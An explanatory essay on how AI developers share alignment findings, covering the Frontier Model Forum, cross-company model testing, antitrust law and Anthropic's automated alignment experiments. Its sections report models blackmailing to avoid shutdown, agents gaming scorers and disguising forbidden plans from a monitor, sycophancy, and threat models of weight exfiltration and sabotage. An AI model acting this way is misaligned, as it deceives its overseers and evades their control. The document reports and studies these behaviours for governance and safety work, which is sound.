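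METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described this risk in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). AI agents inside a company could try to sabotage further research, copy their own weights to computers the company doesn't control, or recruit human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, so tests a company runs just before releasing a model would not catch it. METR compared AI developers to researchers studying dangerous pathogens, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their results.

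A defender can answer that alignment research reduces a larger danger. Suppose later AI systems carry a 10% risk of disaster, and Alder's automated research would cut that to 5% but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster while it runs. The total risk falls from 10% to about 6%. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each do the same research because none of them shares, the total is about 8%, since each program adds its own 1%. In this invented example, sharing makes everyone safer because the other two developers don't have to repeat the risky research.

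That is a good argument for sharing, but it doesn't show that Alder had the right to impose the 1%. No one knows the real figures, either. Alder has more to gain than outsiders do from a low estimate of the danger, so it shouldn't be the only one making it.

A better reply starts from Christiano's expectation that AI systems will become useful for alignment research well before they are catastrophically dangerous. If so, a company could begin with weaker systems, keep them off the internet, and stop before the danger becomes serious. Yudkowsky would answer that research by weak systems won't prevent the disaster he fears. The company would then face pressure to continue with stronger systems, and publishing the early results would not make the later experiments safer.

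### Informing people is not asking them

Even if a company publishes everything promptly, people only learn what it has done. Someone who tells his neighbors that he stores explosives in his cellar has been open with them, but they may still object to the explosives.

Public opinion gives the objection some support. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by the AP-NORC Center in which 64% of US adults said AI in the country is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". The poll covered 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure of 63% from a February survey, so the September result was not a brief reaction to the news.

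Someone could want AI to develop more slowly and still want more alignment research. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Alignment research serves that aim. But if automating it also speeds up the rest of AI development, as Leike thought possible, a company that automates it would be giving people something they want along with the faster development that most of them oppose. The published results don't show how people would weigh the two. They also cover only Americans, although an AI disaster could harm anyone.

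A defender might reply that no one can get consent from everybody. Buchanan and Keohane agree that unanimity is too much to ask, since it would let tyrannies veto valuable institutions, and they would look to democratic governments for consent. On AI, the government and the public seem to disagree sharply. Ortutay and Sanders reported that President Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, and that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Labow added that 39% trust neither major party to handle it well. A government can act legitimately against majority opinion, but a company can't easily treat the government's failure to stop it as the public's permission.

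The company could publish its plans early enough for people to object, seek approval from a public body, and agree in advance to stop if that body refuses. Any of these would come closer to getting people's consent than publishing the results afterward.

### Who can use what a company publishes

Sharing is also supposed to prevent a monopoly, but only a few large companies benefit directly when a shared method takes a lot of computing power to use. Suppose Alder publishes a better way to train honest models, and using it takes ten thousand advanced chips for a month. Birch can use the method, but a university or a small country can't.

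Some results take far fewer resources to use. A university might be able to run a new test for deception on a model that somebody else trained, and if Leike is right about evaluation, checking a finding will often be easier than making it. Alder could also lend computing power to outside researchers, though it may have no duty to do so. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution simply because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. But if Alder wants to claim that publication leaves it without special power, it has to make sure that others can actually use what it publishes.

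Even if Alder lent chips, it would still keep the agents that made the findings. Publishing prevents a monopoly on the results, but a monopoly on the ability to produce them is more dangerous. Alder could publish every alignment result and still have five thousand automated researchers that nobody else can match. It could switch some of them to making its next model more capable, and if that gave it a large enough lead, it could carry out a pivotal act despite having kept nothing about alignment secret.

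Sharing the agents too would remove Alder's advantage, but it would also let every developer speed up its capability research. Bostrom warned that this kind of openness brings more competitors close to the front. A company can therefore keep a dangerous lead or help create a closer race, and publishing alignment results doesn't show which is worse.

### Sharing that stops, and development in secret

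A company that publishes its results can later stop, and OpenAI's founders considered doing so from early on. In an email that Willison (2024) quoted, Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group with enough hardware might use published science to build an unsafe system. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the AI after it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment.

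Nobody can take back a finding that others have already copied, so early sharing keeps some of its value even if the developer later stops. How much depends on how fast the research is growing. Suppose the number of findings Alder's agents produce doubles each month. If Alder publishes everything for ten months and nothing for the next two, it has withheld three quarters of the year's findings. A rule that lets Alder publish two months late would leave the same share unpublished at the end of the year. A promise to share AI-produced research therefore needs a short deadline and some penalty for stopping, or it will fail when the findings matter most.

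A company that keeps developing AGI after it stops sharing its work is doing so in secret. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would make it more likely that people lose control of AI and that a few people gain too much power. If only a small team knows what the newest system can do, fewer people can notice that something is wrong with it. The same few people also decide what the system is for, and outsiders can't contest that decision because they don't know about it.

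Buchanan and Keohane reached a similar view about institutions in general. They compared an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. The buyer can reasonably assume that the car is bad. They wanted a very strong presumption of openness that good reasons could override. They argued that public debate can repair the harm from too much openness, while the public can't respond to something it doesn't know about.

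The first half of that argument doesn't hold for every AI finding. If a company publishes a reliable way to disable safeguards, debate won't make people forget it. That is a reason to withhold the method, but a much weaker reason to hide that a powerful system exists, what it can do, or what rules the company has set for using it.

Companies could still answer that such announcements make rivals hurry, as in the 2013 race model, in which developers often cut safety when they know a rival is close. Kokotajlo used to share this worry. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can regardless, and expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public doesn't. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison works better for governments with large spy agencies than for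 rival American companies, which may learn something from an announcement. His argument also assumes that rivals have few precautions left to drop. If some are still taking precautions, news of a breakthrough could lead them to stop.

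## 2025–2026: What rival developers exchanged, and what competition law allows

A developer that doesn't want to make a finding public can still share it privately with its rivals. In 2025 six large American companies agreed to do this, and two of them tested each other's models. But private arrangements between competitors can draw antitrust scrutiny, and the developers, regulators and outside lawyers disagree about what the law allows.

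### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier AI. The Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies had promised the White House in 2023 to work toward exchanges like these. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum described the three kinds of information that members share:

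- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who might be behind an attack and how it works.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

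All three categories describe dangers, so a better way to train honest models doesn't clearly belong in any of them. But a member that reports a flaw could presumably explain how it fixed the flaw.

Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving their safeguards, designing tests or creating training data that closes a known safety gap. These limits should make companies more willing to share, because a rival isn't supposed to use a warning to build a better product. The limits are probably hard to enforce, since an engineer who has read how another company's model fails can't forget it when working on something else.

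Only Forum members may see the information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, isn't a member, and neither is any startup. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

The public knows little about what the members have exchanged. Early on, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's February 2026 update, reported that members had since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, such as a biology question that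 either a student or an attacker might ask.

In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals were also using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without its developer's permission. The companies have both safety and commercial reasons to prevent this, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and also competes with it. Their cooperation on distillation is therefore little evidence that they would share a finding if doing so meant losing an advantage.

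The Forum credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it hasn't published how many warnings the members exchanged or an example of a model that became safer as a result. The agreement isn't public either. A commenter in the forum thread *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that outsiders therefore can't tell how the Forum enforces it, if it does. The same commenter saw an advantage in private channels because a company's lawyers and press officers might approve sending sensitive research to other developers even if they wouldn't approve publishing it.

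### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and tested each other's models for faults. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Each company relaxed some of its security filters and gave the other special access through its API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. The testers could therefore see more of how a model itself behaved, without getting a copy of its weights.

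Both companies published their results that August. As Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) describes, they used simulated scenarios to see whether the models would help with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but the tests exposed different weaknesses:

| Models | What the testers found |
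|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | The most robust behavior of the models tested |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | More willing to help with misuse, including detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons |
| Anthropic's Claude models | More cautious, but regularly sycophantic, and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions |

OpenAI also tested how often the models made up facts. It reported that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided many errors but made the models less useful. o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

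A rival can provide the kind of outside check Bostrom recommended, because it has a strong incentive to look for faults. It also has an incentive to exaggerate them, so Anthropic's favorable results for o3 are more convincing than the same results from OpenAI would be. The overall verdict is weaker evidence, because a test can miss a problem that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's researchers wrote that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature".

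The companies tested only models that the public could already use, so the exercise couldn't catch a danger before release. Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. The companies may also have wanted to protect their secrets.

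Techzine reported that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. When Felstead wrote about joint testing in March 2026, this exercise was his only example, which suggests that the two companies hadn't made joint testing routine.

### What a rival could do with a published technique

By publishing a technique, a developer can warn rivals of a problem and show them how to fix it without a private agreement. Anthropic did this in May 2026 with *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which described how its researchers had made Claude models behave better in ethical dilemmas.

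In earlier research, Anthropic had put models from across the industry into fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, so Anthropic's rivals needed a remedy too. A developer could train its model on examples of the right behavior, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it helps more to include the reasons for that behavior.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an unofficial summary, reports that before the extra training, the model committed blackmail 22% of the time in a test that tempted it to do so. Training on good responses reduced the rate to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to those same responses reduced it to 3%.

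The researchers also tried training data in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. These examples are quite unlike the blackmail test because the AI itself isn't tempted. Yet 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice improved the model's behavior as much as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test.

It matters even more whether the improvement carries over to situations the researchers didn't train for. In experiments on older Claude models, the advice training cut misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but its results on separate audits did not.

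If Birch wanted to use this, it could have one of its own models draft a few million tokens of difficult questions and careful advice. Its staff could then check a sample by hand and add the text to the next round of training. Birch could do this without Claude's weights or an enormous number of chips, but it would need full access to its own model, a clear account of the values it wants to teach, and audits that resemble neither the training data nor the blackmail test. Without such audits, Birch might make the mistake the paper warns about and train a model that only does well on a familiar test.

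Birch couldn't assume that the method would work equally well on its own model, but it would have good reason to try it. Anthropic has run similar experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download, including versions of Llama and Qwen. It taught them various toy values and released the results. Those experiments also suggest that the technique is modestly dual-use, since a developer could use it to teach a model bad values as well as good ones.

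### How antitrust law treats cooperation

Anthropic didn't need anyone's agreement to publish its technique. When developers act together, American antitrust law becomes relevant, mainly Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade".

A court would first ask whether the companies agreed to anything. If Alder delays a model because of worrying results in its own tests, there is no agreement, even if Birch later does the same for its own reasons. If the companies did agree, the court's approach would depend on the kind of agreement. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", and companies can't defend these by pointing to their benefits. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) mainly warns that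 agreements to limit output usually fall into this category, and that a joint delay could look like one.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected that defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers who say that racing makes their products dangerous would be making a similar argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the companies.

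If a company misjudges what competition law allows, private plaintiffs can sue it for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the cooperation. A cautious company lawyer might therefore forbid an exchange that a court would eventually allow.

### Sharing a safety test

Suppose one developer, Alder, has a test that reveals when a model hides its mistakes. Alder can publish the test without an agreement. If it sends the test privately to a rival, Birch, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and Alder would have a good case, because both companies could still sell whatever they liked and the test might improve their products. The legal risk would grow if they also exchanged release dates or prices, or agreed to hold back any model that failed.

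The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some protection for joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

In practice, companies have been more cautious. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns for the lack of cooperation. The article also cites testimony by Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, that antitrust law made members cautious about even discussing how to spot distillation, and that they hadn't discussed countermeasures at all. In his written statement to a House subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked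 for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

A company can also use antitrust law as an excuse for a silence that protects its lead. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, weakened that excuse in September 2026 when he said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to do so (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Fear of lawsuits may explain why developers avoid discussing joint action, but it can't explain why a developer would decide not to publish a safety technique.

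### Agreeing to delay a model

A joint delay is much riskier. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If Alder's model fails the tests, Alder stops work on it and notifies Birch, which pauses work on similar models. Both resume once they have dealt with the danger.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, but neither can count on the other. A formal agreement gives them more assurance but might be illegal per se. Each could instead sign a separate contract with an auditor who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep the other's product off the market.

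This conflicts directly with what makes a promise credible. Duties to notify, outside checks and penalties for cheating would give Birch reason to trust Alder, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the two companies had an agreement and exactly what it required.

Even public talk about a slowdown can lead to a lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, after Amodei and Altman called for slower development, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

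Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay on pacing as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that these remarks show the companies knew their conduct was legally risky and went ahead.

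The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Two executives can publicly favor the same policy without agreeing to carry it out together. Lehane confirmed only that the companies were working together on safety, which needn't include limiting how fast they develop AI. But the case shows why a lawyer might advise an executive to say less in public about a safety plan, even though the public would benefit from hearing about it.

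### Merging with a rival

Section 7 of the Clayton Act sets a different test for mergers, prohibiting any that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must notify the government before a large merger. Officials often estimate the danger by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. Suppose Alder has 25% of the market, Birch has 30%, and two other developers have 25% and 20%. The total is 2,550. If Alder and Birch merge, it rises by 1,500 to 4,050. Under their 2023 guidelines, federal officials presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800, as this one would.

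Alder and Birch could try to rebut the presumption, but the review might take much of the two years in OpenAI's example trigger. They would also have to keep operating as separate competitors until the review ended, so Alder couldn't cancel its next training run as part of the deal.

Keeping the stop-and-assist promise without a merger might have been even riskier for OpenAI. Felstead notes that if OpenAI only stopped competing, it might be acting alone, which is lawful. But it also promised to assist the rival under "case-by-case agreements", and a court might see the whole arrangement as an agreement between competitors to limit output. The companies could argue about the likely effects in a merger review, but not if a court considered the stop-and-assist arrangement illegal per se. OpenAI's lawyers would therefore have had a reason to advise against the clause even if Microsoft had given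 up its veto.

### Proposed safe harbors

A safe harbor is a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Felstead (2025) surveyed possible reforms in a longer paper, and the debate has since produced several kinds of proposal:

| Proposal | What it would protect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Cooperation that the two agencies describe as acceptable | Doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states |
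| A wider research law | Joint research, plus delays that demonstrably reduce a risk | Delays would need a time limit and outside review |
| A bill on AI security risks | Sharing, assistance and joint delays that address listed dangers | Companies must prove good faith and a purely protective purpose |
| A law that requires pauses | Any pause that the law orders | Congress would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous |

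Guidance would be the easiest to provide. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) responded by asking for a safe harbor broad enough to cover ordinary problems such as hallucinations. A company can already ask the agencies about a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Faster guidance might reassure a company that wants to share a safety test. It would reassure companies planning a joint delay less, because consumers like those who sued in September could still take them to court.

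Congress has dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, so Congress passed an explicit exemption in 2015. In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced a comparable bill for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act.

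According to Just Security, the bill would cover dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, theft by hostile countries and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI. Companies could share information, help each other and coordinate delays to address these dangers. They would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to make the dangers worse. The article describes abuse as highly unlikely, but it isn't a neutral source, because its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors.

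The bill might protect a stop-and-assist agreement in which Alder paused its own work and helped Birch keep an advanced system under control. To qualify, the companies would have to show that they acted exclusively to reduce a listed danger. Giving Alder a share of Birch's profits would make it easier for Alder's investors to accept the deal, but a court could then doubt that reducing the danger was the companies' only purpose, and the deal could lose its legal protection.

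Many people distrust the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he isn't opposed to all cooperation. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning it suspects that the leading companies want to protect themselves from competition.

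In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Another worried that if officials accept safety as a reason to restrict competition, they will have to consider many other social goals too. A third thought developers had already shown that safety doesn't drive their decisions, and preferred regulation to voluntary cooperation.

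These objections are strongest against a broad exemption for joint delays, because an agreement that protects the public could look identical to one that protects profits. They are much weaker against sharing a safety test, which doesn't require anyone to sell less.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

A safe harbor would protect a company from lawsuits, but its employees would still need the company's permission to share anything. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

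The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI has good reason to control what its staff reveal about unreleased models, even to an evaluator it works with. But a researcher working with that evaluator has to explain enough to make the tests useful, and could break a rule in good faith while doing so. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing what Korbak told METR and what OpenAI's policies allowed.

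METR doesn't compete with OpenAI, so antitrust law doesn't explain this dispute. Whoever is right, other researchers who aren't sure what they may say now have a reason to tell evaluators less. The Forum's members agreed in advance on which kinds of information they would share and how recipients could use it. OpenAI could give its staff similar written rules for dealing with evaluators, which would protect both its secrets and the employees whose job is to share some of them.

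## 2026: Publishing alignment results produced by AI

Researchers can tell an outside evaluator only about findings they know of. AI agents now do so much of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic that a company could soon have many alignment results that none of its staff have read. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which agents did most of the work in an alignment study. No AI company has made a binding promise to publish alignment results produced by AI.

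### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday covers its whole research organization, not just alignment research. OpenAI reported that before June 2026 its agents still ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users were using more than $7,000. Agents wrote code, monitored training runs and gave technical help, but did very little high-level planning. People stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

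On this basis, OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a more capable automated researcher by March 2028. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but gives this lower priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. In a separate statement of its plans, OpenAI wrote that it will need AI systems working alongside its staff to make enough progress on alignment.

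Anthropic doesn't publish a figure directly comparable to 3.1, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives several related ones:

| Measure | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Writing code is only part of research |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts lines, not their value |
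| Research staff's estimate of their output with AI, March 2026 | 4 times their output without it | Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower |
| Speedup of code that trains a small model, April 2026 | 52 times, where a skilled person needs 4–8 hours to reach 4 times | People fixed the goal and the test |
| Cases in which the model suggested a better next step than the researcher, April 2026 | 64% of 129 | Anthropic chose cases where the researcher had taken a detour |

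At both companies, agents are strongest when somebody else has chosen the goal and a way to measure success. Anthropic's two experiments had both.

### Nine agents and one research problem

In the April experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had to train a strong model with a weak teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them two small models with public weights. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The weak model labeled thousands of such pairs, with many mistakes, and the strong model had to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes.

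The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. Suppose the teacher judges 60% of pairs correctly, and the strong model would judge 80% correctly if it learned from perfect labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. This doesn't show that an agent is more productive per hour than a person, because the agents worked far more hours than two people could in a week. But at $22 an hour, a company could afford to run many more agents.

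Some of the successful ideas were simple. One method, which scored 0.68, trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them. Another, which scored 0.93, included a reward for reaching the same verdict when the two answers swapped places. The agents did best when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic reported that they still scored almost three times as high as the people. The agents also performed worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

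The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On yes-or-no questions, they changed the answers they were least sure about one at a time, resubmitting to see from the score whether each new answer was right. On a coding task where the model was supposed to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the program instead. Others trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

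Results on other tasks are better evidence because the agents could learn so much from the scoring system. The best method scored 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the model worse at coding. Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the same systems it uses to train its products. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method too simply, but the test produced no evidence that the method would help with a commercial model.

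### Ten failures with existing tests

In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents the more practical job of reducing ten known alignment failures in small models. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about half an hour of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on several public tests.

The researchers made the agents' work easier for people to check. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, its data and its reasons. The system then locked the text, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result. A second Claude model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two didn't match.

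The best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they covered seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest because the people submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while an agent could learn from every attempt. Agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own.

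The agents' best scores are also somewhat inflated, because each is the highest of roughly 150. If 150 useless methods all had the same true score, and chance typically moved a measured score by two points, the highest measured score would be about five points above the true one. The tests on unseen questions and larger models make it unlikely that luck explains the main result, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

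A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent imitated the test in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor was a Claude model and might miss tricks that a person would notice. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

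They then had a model improve a slightly more capable one, which is closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the safety gap in an automated audit. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training had closed 72%. This is more promising than April's test on Sonnet 4, but the agent had worked directly to improve its results on that audit, which covered only the ten failures. A developer couldn't conclude that 2,400 examples would replace the rest of its alignment training.

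### What Anthropic released

For the April study, Anthropic published a detailed report, the code, the datasets, the human baselines and an environment where others can run their own agents. For the August study, it published the paper, the code and the tests. It did not list the agents' full transcripts as released for either study, though the August paper quotes from some of them.

Anyone with one suitable chip can check a method from the August study in about half an hour. Finding it took far more training time, since 150 half-hour attempts add up to 75 hours for a single failure. Sharing the method therefore saves other developers most of that time. Outsiders can't repeat the test on Opus 4.8, because Anthropic hasn't given them the early version of the model.

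The missing transcripts would be useful too. Wen and colleagues point out that scientists usually publish their successes and leave out the promising ideas that failed, while agents record everything automatically. Those records could keep other researchers from repeating the same mistakes. They would also show how many attempts came before the successful one, which readers need to know to judge how much of the result was luck.

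Publishing also lets others criticize how a claim is worded. The August paper exists in two versions. One says in its title that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures". The other, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), makes narrower claims that fit the evidence better. It drops "reliably", limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure, and says that the methods "largely" preserved the models' other abilities, a qualifier missing from the first version.

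### Proposals for openness

Anthropic chose to publish these studies and could choose to withhold later ones. OpenAI's closest equivalent to publication by default is a blog for alignment researchers, though the company still decides what goes on it. In the first post, *Hello World*, OpenAI said it would share work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published", including unfinished ideas, so that others could criticize it early.

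OpenAI also wants the law to require frontier developers to report their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It plans to keep reporting its own progress without such a law, while protecting "security and proprietary information". The public would learn from these reports how fast research is moving, but developers wouldn't have to include any alignment findings. The reports also depend on a company's willingness to share bad news. Two days after OpenAI called for a norm of public disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that it had failed to disclose the incident.

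A company can instead show its work to vetted outsiders. METR did this kind of review for its Frontier Risk Report, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta taking part. A METR staff member described the difficulties in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months only a few people at METR could see everything, and when they were able to talk to more of their peers, they heard many considerations they had missed. A friend of the staff member compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

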